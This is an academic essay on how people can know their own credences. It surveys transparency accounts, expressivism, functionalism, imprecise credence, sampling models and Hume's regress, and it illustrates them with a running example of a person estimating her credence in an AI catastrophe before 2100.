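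Dogramaci is more optimistic, because he doesn't require "likely" to refer to a probability in the world. He relies on credal expressivism, a view about the language of uncertainty that Eric Swanson has defended and that Yalcin (2007) outlines in *Epistemic Modals*. On this view, someone who says "Ed is probably late" expresses a high credence that Ed is late. The sentence doesn't describe the speaker's confidence or state a fact about probability.

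Yalcin compares this with ordinary assertion. If Cleopatra says that Antony's fleet outnumbers the enemy's, she expresses a belief, but she is talking about the fleets. Likewise, someone who says that it is probably raining can express their credence in rain without saying that they have it. This distinction explains why, as Yalcin points out, it sounds contradictory to say "Suppose it is raining and it probably is not raining", while there is nothing wrong with supposing that it is raining and that I am confident it isn't. People are often confident and wrong, so "probably" can't simply mean "I am confident that".

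Dogramaci uses this to extend Evans's method to credences:

1. Evans considers whether there will be a third world war, by thinking about whatever bears on it.
2. He reaches a state of mind that he would put into words as "There probably will be".
3. By the ordinary transparency method, he concludes "I believe that there probably will be a third world war".
4. Believing that there probably will be a war is the same thing as having a high credence that there will be one.
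5. So he concludes "I have a high credence that there will be a third world war".

The fourth step goes beyond a theory of what people do when they speak. To support it, Dogramaci cites Stephen Schiffer's example of Sally, whose credence that she left her glasses in her office is 0.5. Sally would say there is a fifty-fifty chance that the glasses are there, and Schiffer takes this to be just another description of the same credence.

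If the fourth step is right, people who reason this way have a guarantee like the one Byrne claims for his rule. Nobody can reason from "probably p" without accepting it, and to accept it is to have a high credence in p, so the conclusion "I have a high credence in p" is true even if p is very improbable. But someone who used "probably" to talk about objective chance would not have this guarantee, as Ida's coin shows.

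Dogramaci also offers a version for people who accept Carruthers's theory that we know our own attitudes by interpreting ourselves. Someone who notices that they have silently said "There probably will be a war" has evidence, unavailable to anyone else, that their credence is high. This requires only that what people say is *some* evidence of what they think. The method doesn't work for credences that people never put into words, and it can mislead. Carruthers warns that other motives influence inner speech, just as they influence speech aloud. Someone who has spent the evening with frightened friends may think "We're probably doomed" partly out of sympathy.

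### Order, ratios and sums

"Probably" covers a wide range of credences. In Yalcin's formal theory, a body of information supports "probably p" whenever it gives p a probability above one half, so the word fits both 0.51 and 0.99. Other expressions, such as "almost certainly" and "a slim chance", are more specific, but a list of them gives little more than the order of someone's credences. Dogramaci wants people to be able to know the distances between their credences too.

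Dogramaci argues that your betting preferences would settle only the order of your credences, not their exact values, even if you knew all your preferences by introspection, knew exactly how much you valued every prize and always chose the bet you judged best.

His own suggestion is to use the ratios that people express in ordinary speech. A person considering a die might judge that it is twice as likely to land on some number from 1 to 6 as to land on an even number. On the expressivist view, they can infer that their credence in "even" is half their credence in "1 to 6". They are certain that it will land on one of the six numbers, so their credence in "even" is 0.5. They might also judge that 2, 4 and 6 are each a third as likely as "even". Then:

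- credence in 2 = credence in 4 = credence in 6 = 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6
- 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2 = credence in "even"

The person has now found, without consulting any number in their head, that these credences add up as the rules of probability require. Everyday language can also express finer distinctions, as in two examples Dogramaci borrows from Swanson. "Five to one that it rained" corresponds to a credence of 5/6, and "It's between two and three times likelier that it rained than that it snowed" might express an imprecise credence.

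Dogramaci admits that introspection becomes less reliable as the distinctions become finer, and that he has no account for credences that don't divide neatly. In his example, a sports fan has a credence that either Home or Visitor will win, but it is unclear how the fan could know that this equals the sum of their credences in each team winning. With a die, anyone can work out the ratios by looking at its six similar faces. The fan may feel only that Home is somewhat more likely to win than Visitor and that a draw is quite possible, and those feelings can't be added up.

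Dice are also a poor test of introspection. Someone who knows how dice work can calculate what their credences should be and report the result without noticing how confident they are. The sports case is a better test, but Dogramaci's method helps least there.

### Whether this still counts as considering the world

Tang anticipates the appeal to expressivism. He argues that if a person who says "It's 80% likely" is only expressing their confidence, then they aren't making a judgement about p. They may well learn how confident they are from their own answer, but that doesn't support the view that credences are transparent.

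Tang seems right about transparency as he defines it. But Dogramaci mainly wants to show that people have a special way of knowing their own credences, and he could show this even if the method isn't transparent in that sense. Dogramaci's proposal also handles the cases that the other proposals can't. Ida can say "It's fifty-fifty" about the coin, Callum can say that the tumour is as likely to be benign as not, and someone who has forgotten their evidence can still say "probably". Dogramaci notes that people talk of half a chance of heads even when they know the coin is biased.

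However, these answers fit because they come from the person's confidence. Evans's idea was appealing because it seemed to explain self-knowledge by the ability to form views about the world, which everyone needs anyway. Dogramaci's account also requires people to be good at putting their confidence into words. They must say "probably" when they are fairly confident and "possibly" when they are less so, and the five steps don't explain how they do this. The steps also don't resolve Gertler's worry about timing, since a person who thinks about the war for a few minutes before saying "probably" may have become confident during those minutes.

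*Knowledge of One's Own Credences* (2025) gives another transparency account, describing circumstances in which a person has reason to be certain what one of their credences is.

### Amy's package

Transparency theorists could also argue that a credence is a belief about evidential probability. People could then find out their credences the same way they find out their other beliefs. Dogramaci later adopted this view. In *Belief about Probability*, Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) argue that a high credence in rain is an all-or-nothing belief that rain is highly probable, so the degree is part of what the person believes.

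*Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz 2025) discusses the best-known objection to this view, which Lennertz calls the Inscrutable Evidence Argument. It works like Tang's mathematical case. In an example from Jason Konek that Lennertz adds detail to, Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if a huge prime number ends in 1 or 3. The number is 2^82,589,933 − 1, the largest known prime when Lennertz was writing. Amy knows that it must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, but hasn't calculated which.

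1. Amy is 50% confident that the package has arrived.
2. She knows that her evidence settles the question, so she believes that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1.
3. So she doesn't believe that the evidential probability is 0.5.
4. So her credence of 0.5 isn't a belief that the evidential probability is 0.5.

The calculation is easy. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the pattern 2, 4, 8, 6, and 82,589,933 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The power therefore ends in 2, the prime ends in 1, and the package has arrived. Amy's evidence supported this as strongly as possible all along, but she was only 50% confident because she hadn't done the calculation.

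Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that in cases like this the person is unsure about some other probability. They describe a meteorologist who knows that the data make rain either very likely or very unlikely, but also knows that a drug has impaired their ability to interpret data. The meteorologist's credence in rain is 0.5. Buchanan and Dogramaci hold that the meteorologist has one belief about how probable the data make rain, and another about how probable rain is. Only the second counts as their credence in rain. It could even be correct, since their total evidence includes the fact about the drug.

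Callum might say something similar about his own inexperience, though Buchanan and Dogramaci admit that how evidence about one's own reliability should count is controversial. The reply is less convincing for Amy. Buchanan and Dogramaci say that someone who is 50% confident of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) believes that its evidential probability is 0.5. But if mathematical truths have an evidential probability of 1, as Tang assumes, that belief must be false, and no one who knows how evidential probability works would hold it.

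Lennertz gives a different answer, based on the distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. To accept a claim is to rely on it for some purpose without being committed to its truth. You might accept Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land, even though you believe Einstein's theory is correct. In another example, Zelda has complicated views about tipping, and as she keeps recalculating the tip for her table, the answer alternates between $45 and $55. Her parking meter is running out, so she accepts that the tip is $50, although she knows this is wrong, and asks each of the five diners for $10.

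Amy might do the same with her package. She can accept that it is 50% likely to have arrived, which would explain why she takes a bet at even odds or asks a neighbour to check the porch. Lennertz sees two ways to develop the idea. Either accepting a probability is also a way of having a credence, or only beliefs about probability are credences and Amy merely acts as though she had a credence of 0.5. He tentatively favours the second view, partly because it is less clear that everything a person accepts has to be consistent.

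Neither option seems quite right about Amy. She could decide to accept a probability of 90% for some purpose, but that wouldn't make her any more confident that the package was on the porch. And it is odd to deny that she is about as confident that it has arrived as that it hasn't. Still, Lennertz's distinction matters for anyone who asks people for probabilities. People can partly choose what they accept, and can accept different things for different purposes. Someone who decides to accept 50% will know that they accept it, because they made that decision, but the number may not match any credence they had beforehand.

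### Applying the method to AI catastrophe

Suppose Nadia, a software engineer who has followed the debate about AI for years, wants to know how confident she is that AI will kill most humans before 2100. She starts by asking herself whether it will, and answers "I don't think so", which would fit a credence of either 0.001 or 0.4.

When she asks for the frequency of such events, she is in the same position as Ida was with the Big Bang. AI has never killed most humans, and this could hardly happen more than once before 2100. She could look at inventions that people feared would end the world, none of which has, and get a figure of 0, or look at what happened to other large animals once humans had spread across their continent and get a much higher one. Her own confidence is probably somewhere between the two, but she can't tell where from either figure.

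Asking for the objective chance might work if Nadia thinks the outcome depends on decisions that companies and governments have yet to make. She might then judge the chance to be about 10% and be about 10% confident. But if she thinks it's already settled whether very capable AI systems can be controlled, she is like Ida with the coin, and can say only that the chance is either very low or very high.

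Nadia may also rely on other people, as Jack relies on Sue. If a researcher she trusts says the catastrophe will happen, her confidence should probably rise, but she still won't know the chance of it happening. Her case is messier than Jack's, because Jack had no view of his own and heard from only one person. Nadia has heard confident predictions on both sides, from people whose track records on this kind of question she doesn't know.

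The evidential question, "How strongly does my evidence support it?", resembles several of Tang's cases at once. Nadia formed her view from articles, talks and conversations, most of which she has forgotten, so the evidence she can now recall may support a very different number from the one that matches her confidence. She can't follow some of the technical arguments, so she is also in Callum's position. Her case may also resemble that of Ida's mathematical statement, if known facts already imply that a certain way of training AI systems will fail but nobody has worked this out.

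Nadia might also find no flaw in an argument that puts the probability at 30%, and admit that her evidence supports 30%, but be nowhere near that confident. Buchanan and Dogramaci count a mismatch like this as irrational in clear cases, but they insist that it is possible, because a belief about how probable something is differs from a belief about how probable one's evidence makes it. If Nadia answered "30%", she would be giving her opinion of the argument rather than reporting how confident she is.

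Nadia can learn more with Dogramaci's method. She thinks about AI, without worrying about which kind of probability she means, and says "It's unlikely, but not *that* unlikely". She can infer that her credence is fairly low but well above zero. She may also find that the catastrophe seems less likely to her than a pandemic that kills a hundred million people, and so learn something about the order of her credences. A ratio is harder to find. If she tries "half as likely" and then "a fifth as likely", both may sound about right, and she can't count outcomes to decide between them, as she could with a six-sided die.

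Sums pose a worse problem. AI could kill most humans because people used it as a weapon, or because it acted against everyone's wishes. Leaving aside cases that involve both, Nadia's credence that one or the other will happen should equal the sum of her credences in each. Like the sports fan with Home and Visitor, she can't check by introspection whether it does. She could adjust one figure to make them add up, but then she would be revising her answers, and perhaps her credences, to fit the rule.

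Finally, Nadia may need a number to decide, say, how much to donate to AI safety research. She settles on 10%, as Zelda settled on $50, because it is easy to work with and not obviously wrong. For a different decision she might have used 5%. She knows exactly what she has accepted, and the next time a colleague asks how confident she is, 10% will probably be the first number that comes to mind.

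## Theories and models of whether there is a definite credence to find

Nadia settled on 10% for convenience, but she may have had no exact credence in an AI catastrophe. Theories of credence disagree about whether she had one and where she should have looked for it.

### Lewis: a credence explains behaviour

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out from these what he believes and wants. As Dogramaci explains it, Lewis's solution uses two principles. Rationalization is the principle that we should look for beliefs and desires on which Karl's choices, including some he would make in other situations, maximise expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values Karl puts on its possible outcomes, each multiplied by his credence in that outcome. Charity is the principle that we should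 give Karl the credences that would be rational given everything he has seen and heard.

This is a form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour. A low credence in rain is, roughly, the state that leads Karl to leave his umbrella at home unless carrying it is hardly any trouble. Karl learns his own credences as he would learn a neighbour's, by applying a theory of people that everybody implicitly knows. Nadia would have to consider how much she donates, which jobs she would turn down and what she would give up to make a catastrophe slightly less likely. She would then work out which credence best explains these choices.

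Dogramaci points out that Lewis's view is compatible with introspection, since Nadia might also have a quicker way of learning what her behaviour would show. But on Lewis's view, even her sincere report of "10%" is right only if a credence of 10% is the one that makes sense of her choices.

A person may have no definite credence in AI catastrophe. Suppose that 20% would be the rational credence given everything Nadia has read, but her donations and career make sense only if her credence is 1%. Lewis's principle of Charity then supports 20%, and his principle of Rationalization supports 1%. Lewis accepted that a person's credence may be indeterminate when the principles conflict.

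Lewis (1983), in his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as though Karl were the only one of his kind. One could develop this by saying that a state counts as a credence of 0.1 because of what it usually does in human beings, even if it does something else in Karl. Eriksson and Hájek's Zen monk, who has credences but no inclination to bet, would then be less of a problem, because his states would incline most people to bet. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, also defends the link between credences and preferences against such cases. But if credences depend on what states usually do in human beings, Nadia could no longer rely on her own behaviour to find her credence, because her behaviour might be unusual.

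### Why choices do not fix a number

Mathematicians and philosophers have proved several representation theorems, which seem to offer a way to calculate exact credences from choices. A typical theorem assumes that a person's preferences meet certain conditions, such as transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. It shows that exactly one set of probabilities, together with a suitable scale of values, represents this person as maximising expected utility. If those probabilities are the person's credences, anyone who knew enough of Nadia's preferences could calculate her credence in an AI catastrophe to any number of decimal places.

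Lewis didn't trust these results, and thought that choices leave some attitudes radically underdetermined. Dogramaci counts Hampton (1994), in *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason*, among the most powerful critics of using the theorems in this way. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give a general critique, which begins by noting that being *representable* as having certain credences is different from having them. For example, a cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank clerk without being one.

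Their main example is Sherlock Holmes, whose preferences initially meet all the theorem's conditions. A blow to the head gives him the credences and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would do it, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities as before, but they no longer match his credences. The objection that a blow to the head couldn't do this relies on an extra assumption about how minds work, which isn't part of the theorem.

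Dogramaci credits Hampton, Eriksson and Hájek, and Meacham and Weisberg with showing that the uniqueness is also less impressive than it sounds. A simple example shows why. Ada's credence in rain is 0.1, and she values a bet by multiplying the prize by her credence. Ben's credence in rain is 0.01, but he multiplies the prize by the *square root* of his credence:

- Ada: 0.1 × $100 = $10
- Ben: √0.01 × $100 = 0.1 × $100 = $10

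Ada and Ben will both pay up to $10 for a ticket that is worth $100 if it rains. If all of Ben's credences are the squares of Ada's and they want the same things, they will always make the same choices, so nobody could tell from their behaviour which of them has a credence of 0.1. Ben's credences break the rules of probability, since he has 0.25 in a fair coin landing heads and 0.25 in tails, which add up to only 0.5. But the theorem selects Ada's credences only because it excludes credences that break those rules.

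Lewis could reply that Charity tells us to treat people as rational, so we should give both of them Ada's credences. Dogramaci doubts this would satisfy the critics, since the fact that someone *might* be living up to an ideal is no reason to think they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* gives a better reply, that expected utility may be the best explanation of the person's choices. That would be persuasive if people reliably maximised expected utility, but Meacham and Weisberg cite a lot of evidence that they don't. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. Psychologists also have rival models that predict choices better. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, for instance, people weight outcomes by something other than their probabilities, so Ben may be closer to ordinary people than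 Ada.

Lyle Zynda accepts that choices can't distinguish Ada from Ben and concludes that there is no difference between them. On his view, only the order of a person's credences is real, and the choice of numbers is like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Nadia could then truly say that she finds a pandemic more likely than an AI catastrophe, but "10%" wouldn't describe anything more about her. Meacham and Weisberg think this view leaves out too much. If you could stake a prize on either 2 + 2 = 4 or George W. Bush being an alien, you would hardly need to think, but you might hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The natural explanation is that your credences in the first pair are far apart and those in the second pair are close together, which an order alone can't capture.

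So if credences are only what choices reveal, there is probably no exact number for Nadia to find. If they are something more, there could be one, but her choices might not reveal it.

### Holton and Horgan: are there credences at all?

Other philosophers doubt that people have exact credences. Terry Horgan argued in 2017 that it is a psychological myth that people have a precise degree of confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, in practically every proposition they understand. He also thinks evidence supports a claim to an exact degree only in special circumstances, such as those involving a well-shuffled pack of cards. The arguments about AI presumably don't provide that kind of support. Jackson reports that Horgan and Richard Holton both deny that people have precise credences but accept that people are more confident of some things than others.

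Holton goes further than Horgan, arguing in 2014 that people can't form credences at all, at least in their explicit thinking. One of his reasons is that credences would take too much work. A person with credences in everything would have to keep track of all the possibilities that other people dismiss, and of how likely each would be given each of the others. Holton thinks people mostly settle questions instead, much as they settle on a plan for the day. In one experiment he cites, some people read a story in which an animal was *probably* a dog, and others read that it definitely was. Both groups thought the animal about equally likely to chew slippers, although the first group remembered the "probably".

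Holton also notes that people say "I believe there's a 10% chance of rain", never "I believe to the 10% level that it will rain". He found no examples of the second form in a large database of American English. This suggests that the probability is part of *what* they believe. Mathematicians worked out the theory of numerical probability only in the seventeenth century, and Holton finds it more plausible that people then began to have beliefs about a new subject than that they had been using exact credences for millennia without noticing.

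Holton's main argument uses an example of a medical test. Suppose that 1% of women in some group have breast cancer, and that a test is positive for 90% of the women who have it and 9% of those who don't. How likely is a woman with a positive result to have cancer?

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09

The problem is much easier when expressed as counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of those test positive, as do about 89 of the other 990. So 9 of the 98 women with positive results have cancer, again about 9%. In a survey of experienced doctors Holton cites, fewer than one in ten solved a problem like this when it was given in percentages, but about half did when it was given in counts. If people reasoned with credences, he argues, percentages should be easier, because they directly give the degrees of confidence the calculation needs. Counts are easier because the arithmetic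 is simpler, so people seem to be doing arithmetic *about* probabilities.

This seems right about people doing sums with numbers they've been given, but it is less informative about Nadia, who has been uneasy about AI for years and has never calculated anything. Holton thinks people like her have a partial belief, which is much less structured than a credence. In his example, someone hears rumours about a friend, Brutus, and stops telling him secrets. This person takes seriously both that Brutus is honourable and that he isn't. They needn't have any view about which is more likely, let alone by how much.

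Weatherson (2016), in *Games, Beliefs and Credences*, agrees with Holton that people often have beliefs about what is probable, and adds an argument. In his example, Paula thinks Richard III probably murdered his nephews. Pip thinks Paula is probably right, so he thinks Richard *probably* probably did it. Pip's thought makes sense if "probably" is part of what each of them believes, but it is hard to see how a person could have one degree of confidence inside another.

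However, Weatherson thinks Holton is wrong to conclude that credences don't exist, because they can be built from comparisons of confidence, and people are obviously more confident in some things than in others. He takes the method from a remark by Ramsey. Suppose exactly one of three things must happen and you are equally confident of each. If you are exactly as confident of rain as you are that one of the first two will happen, your credence in rain is 2/3. For Nadia to have a credence of 1/10 in an AI catastrophe, she would have to be exactly as confident of it as she is that ticket 7 will win a fair lottery with ten tickets.

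Weatherson admits that most people's comparisons don't fix an exact number for everything. Nadia may be more confident that there will be a catastrophe than that ticket 7 will win a lottery with a hundred tickets, and less confident of it than that a fair coin will land heads, but undecided how it compares with ticket 7 winning a lottery with ten. Her comparisons would then put her credence between 1% and 50%. He also grants that the numbers don't really explain what anyone does. If Nadia starts donating because she has become more worried, the change in her relative confidence explains this, and the numbers are only a convenient way to describe that change. Holton could reply that these concessions give him most of what he wanted. But Weatherson's view still leaves Nadia with something definite to look for, and it suggests that she would do better to compare AI with lotteries than to wait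 for a percentage to come to mind.

*Belief and cognitive limitations* (2015) disputes Holton's argument that credences are too much work, on the grounds that adding all-or-nothing beliefs to a person's credences doesn't solve the problem of having too many possibilities to consider. Carruthers, in *Belief and Knowledge*, agrees with Holton that people don't have graded beliefs, but he thinks their judgements can contain a rough, non-numerical representation of how likely something is. He says that nearly every animal species researchers have studied has such representations. If so, people may well have had a sense of likelihood long before the seventeenth century. This sense is probably like the one that lets you see at a glance that one crowd is about twice as big as another without knowing how many people are in either. So Nadia could have a real quantity in her head without having a percentage.

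Holton is more persuasive about how stable beliefs are. He argues that people who have settled a question can reasonably leave it closed when they meet contrary evidence, even if the same evidence would have left them undecided had they known it from the start. A credence, by contrast, should shift a little with each new piece of evidence. Weatherson accepts this difference, though he thinks people's changing confidence helps to explain when they reopen a question. Someone who decided in 2020 that AI would never be dangerous may have had no reason to update an estimate since. If a survey asks them for a percentage, they have to reopen the question.

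### What a range would represent

Nadia might prefer to answer "5 to 30%", and many people who take surveys say they have a range in mind. Philosophers usually represent an imprecise credence by a set of probability functions, each of which assigns an exact number to every proposition the person has a view about. On Weatherson's version, Nadia is more confident of one thing than another if and only if *every* function in her set gives it a higher number. Suppose some of her functions give an AI catastrophe 5% and others 30%, while all of them give a particular pandemic 20%. Then she is neither more confident of one than the other nor equally confident of both.

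But people who say "5 to 30%" may still have an exact credence. Nadia's may be 0.13, though she can tell only roughly where it lies. Or, like Ida with her coin, she may have an exact credence but be unsure of the objective chance. Only someone who has no exact degree of confidence has an imprecise credence.

One test uses an urn with 100 balls, 15 of them red. Nadia can't say whether an AI catastrophe is more likely than drawing a red ball. Someone then replaces a white ball with a red one. If she had found the two equally likely, drawing red should now seem more likely. If she still can't say, her credence isn't exactly 15%. Philosophers often take this as a sign that a person has no exact credence, but someone with a credence of 13% and a poor sense of it could hesitate in the same way. Forcing Nadia to choose wouldn't do much to show whether she has an exact credence, since she would pick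 something whether or not she had one.

A range has two edges, and neither is easier to find than a single number. To find her lower edge, Nadia could start with one red ball and keep adding more. With one, she is sure that the catastrophe is more likely than drawing red, but by ten she no longer is. She would struggle to say whether she stopped being sure at the fourth ball or the sixth, and there may be no fact about it. A theory that gives her a range of exactly 5% to 30% is therefore too precise, as is one that gives her exactly 13%.

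Replacing a single credence with a range doesn't solve functionalism's problem either. Suppose Ben's behaviour can't show that his credence in rain is 0.01 rather than Ada's 0.1. Dogramaci considers representing such a person's credence with a set of numbers. A set that leaves out 0.01 is no improvement, and if the set includes 0.01, functionalists still have to explain why it is included, since nothing in Ben's choices singles it out.

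However, Nadia can give a *bound* without finding an edge. Her comparisons with the hundred-ticket lottery and the coin already let her truthfully say "between 1% and 50%". Wider bounds are more likely to be right but less useful. People who give ranges rarely say whether they mean bounds like these or the edges of what they think, and the two can be very different.

### Samples from memory and imagination

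Some psychologists and philosophers think that people judge how likely something is by drawing samples. A person asked about rain tomorrow recalls or imagines several similar days and notices how many are wet. Thomas Icard (2016) turned this idea into an account of credence in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*. On his view, a person's probability for rain is their mind's tendency to produce a rainy day when it draws a sample. If it would do so one time in ten, their probability is 0.1.

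On this account, by contrast, Nadia could have an exact credence that she can't observe directly, just as a bent coin can have an exact bias that nobody can see from one toss. Suppose that 10% of the samples her mind produces end in catastrophe, and that she draws ten each time someone asks for her credence. If she reports the share that end in catastrophe, she will say 0% about 35% of the time, 10% about 39% of the time, and 20% or more the remaining 26% of the time. Her answer can therefore vary from day to day without her having changed her mind. She would need about 900 samples to get the typical error down to one percentage point.

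In *Surprisingly Rational* (2014), Fintan Costello and Paul Watts add a further source of error. They assume that people sometimes misread a sample, counting a dry day as wet or a wet day as dry. Let *p* be the true share of wet days in memory and *d* the chance of misreading any one of them, with *d* below one half. A person counts a day as wet in two cases:

- it was wet and they read it correctly, with probability *p*(1 − *d*)
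- it was dry and they misread it, with probability (1 − *p*)*d*

Adding these gives the average stated probability:

*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*d* = (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*

With *d* = 0.1, this is 0.8*p* + 0.1, which has a large effect on small probabilities:

| Underlying probability | Average stated probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% |

Misreadings raise low probabilities because there are far more non-events to misread as events than events to misread as non-events. Someone whose underlying probability is 10% will on average state a number only 1.7 times as high as someone whose underlying probability is 1%.

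Costello and Watts support the model with a prediction about sums. For any two events A and B, probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

In the model, the noise adds *d* to each of the first two terms and to each of the two that are subtracted, so it cancels out and the average should still be 0. When Costello and Watts asked people about ordinary weather, the averages were close to 0, even though the same people's answers broke other rules of probability. So incoherent answers may come from coherent credences that people read badly.

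Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater explain the same pattern without misreading in *The Bayesian Sampler* (2020). In their model, people read their samples correctly but allow for having only a few of them. Someone who recalls eight days, all of them dry, would be rash to conclude that rain is impossible, so they move their estimate towards 50%. If *S* of their *N* samples are wet, they say

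(*S* + *β*) / (*N* + 2*β*)

where *β* sets how far they move it. With eight samples and *β* = 1, the average answer is again 0.8*p* + 0.1, so an underlying 1% still comes out as 10.8% and an underlying 10% as 18%. The two models differ in what they predict for conditional probabilities, such as the probability of rain given that it is cold, and there Zhu and colleagues found that theirs fitted people's average answers better. Which model better described the spread of individual answers depended on how many samples they assumed people draw.

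In Nadia's case, the models differ most over whether her answer of 18% is a mistake. If Costello and Watts are right, it is a distorted report of an underlying 10%. If Zhu and colleagues are right, it is a sensible estimate that allows for thin evidence, and it isn't obvious whether her credence is the 10% or the 18%. In their model, a single answer can also reveal little about the underlying probability. With eight samples and *β* = 1, the lowest number she can state is 10%. She would give that answer about 92% of the time if her underlying probability were 1%, and about 43% of the time if it were 10%.

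If introspecting once gives a noisy reading of your credence, averaging several readings should help. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people factual questions with percentage answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them to guess again either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as another person's guess, and one made three weeks later helped about a third as much. Presumably people remember their first guess less well after three weeks, so the new one is more independent.

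Nadia could try this by writing down a number now and another next month without looking at the first. The average should be a steadier guide to what she tends to say. But averaging removes only the random part of the error, so in both models the average would settle around 18% if her underlying probability were 10%. Vul and Pashler could also check their participants' guesses against the right answers, but no one knows the right answer about AI catastrophe.

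Costello and Watts, and Zhu and colleagues, fitted their models to judgements about ordinary events like the weather, so applying them to an AI catastrophe is an extrapolation. Nadia remembers thousands of wet and dry days, but no AI catastrophes. She would have to imagine her samples, and they might depend on the last film she saw or the last article she read. In that case, her answers might not reflect any stable tendency. The formula could also easily mislead her if she used it to correct her own number. With *d* = 0.1, a stated 10% corresponds to an underlying probability of 0, and a stated 5% to one below 0, which is impossible. Someone who says 5% on average must have a *d* of 0.05 or less, and a value that fits their judgements about rain may not fit their judgements about AI.

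## Probability theory on agents who are unsure of their own credences

If one answer is only a noisy reading of a credence, as the sampling models imply, Nadia should be somewhat unsure what her credence in an AI catastrophe is. Probability theory can represent this doubt as a second-order credence, which is a credence about one's own credence. She might be 80% confident that her credence is between 5% and 15%. But an argument nearly three centuries old suggests that once people start to doubt their own judgement, they end up with no confidence in anything.

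### Hume's regress

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume wrote that even an expert mathematician doesn't fully trust a new proof, and grows more confident by rechecking it and hearing that colleagues accept it. He argued that a sensible person therefore corrects any judgement by considering how often they have been wrong before. But this correction is also a judgement that could be mistaken, so it needs correcting too, and so on forever. Hume thought that each correction must remove a little confidence, until none was left.

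*Knowledge of One's Own Credences*, a chapter by Ted Parent, puts the problem in terms of credences. Suppose someone assesses their credence in p as 0.95, but is only 90% sure that the assessment is right. Let *x* be the probability of p if the assessment is wrong. The total is then

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × *x* = 0.855 + 0.1*x*

| *x* | Total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 |
| 0.5 | 0.905 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.954 |

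The total falls below 0.95 only when *x* does. An assessment can be too low, so doubting it needn't reduce confidence. Nor could doubt reduce confidence in everything, because someone with a credence of 0.95 in p has 0.05 in its being false, and the two must still add up to 1 after any correction, so lowering one raises the other. For people who start with a low number, doubt may well push it up. If Nadia assesses her credence in a catastrophe as 10%, is 90% sure of that assessment, and takes *x* to be 0.5, her total is 14%.

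An endless series of doubts is less destructive than Hume supposed, too. Peijnenburg and Atkinson argue that the original claim can still have a definite probability. Suppose that p is 95% likely if a certain check on it is sound and 50% likely if it isn't, that the soundness of the check depends on a further check in the same way, and so on. With no doubts the probability of p is 0.95. With one round of doubt it is 0.9275, and with two it is about 0.917. The figures settle at the number *q* for which

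*q* = 0.95*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*)

which is about 0.909. They would sink to 0 only if a failed check made the claim before it certainly false, and a slip in someone's reasoning rarely does that.

Hume didn't think that anyone loses all belief this way. He wrote that people can no more stop judging than stop breathing, and that after a correction or two the thinking becomes so forced that it hardly affects what they believe. That seems right about most people, who would struggle to say how sure they are of their own credences.

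His argument also conflates two doubts that Nadia could have separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when someone points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She may know exactly how confident she is and doubt only whether she *should* be that confident. In *Evidence*, Dorst gives a formal model in which a rational person can be certain what their credences are but unsure whether the evidence supports them. Hume was mostly writing about the doctor's kind of doubt, which can be a good reason to change one's mind. Being unsure what one's credence *is* doesn't give one the same reason. For a coherent person, the total in Parent's example is their credence in p. If that credence is 0.95, then *x* must also be 0.95, and the doubt hasn't lowered the credence.

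### Certainty by reflex

Parent avoids the problem differently, by describing circumstances in which a person can be certain of their credence, so the erosion never starts. Someone might, for example, say "The probability of p is 0.95" as a kind of reflex.

1. As a matter of psychological law, a reflex-like utterance of this sort expresses the speaker's own judgement.
2. So the speaker judges that the probability of p is 0.95.
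3. Lewis's Principal Principle requires, roughly, that someone who is sure of the objective chance of p, and has no better information, should have a credence in p equal to that chance.
4. So a rational speaker has a credence of 0.95 in p.
5. Anyone who notices that they have made such an utterance therefore has a reason to be certain that their credence is 0.95.

Parent offers this as only a partial solution. Certainty requires a psychological law without exceptions, and speakers who can tell a reflexive answer from a considered or habitual one. Nadia, for example, may say "10%" automatically just because she once settled on it as a convenient figure. Speakers must also be certain that they are rational at that moment, since an irrational person's credence may not match their judgement about probability. Finally, the Principal Principle is about chance, but Ida, who is 50% confident that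 her coin will land heads and knows that the chance is 0 or 1, would have to mean something other than chance by "The probability is 0.5".

### Whether second-order credences make sense

A simpler way to stop the regress would be to deny that there are credences about credences. Parent argues that the Principal Principle rules this out, but many founders of subjective probability were suspicious of such higher-order credences.

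Pearl (1987), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, imagines a mental thermometer that takes in propositions and gives out degrees of certainty. It isn't clear how anyone could apply it to its own readings. Nor can anyone check a probability by waiting for the event, because once it has rained, the probability of rain is 1, whether it was 0.3 or 0.4 the day before.

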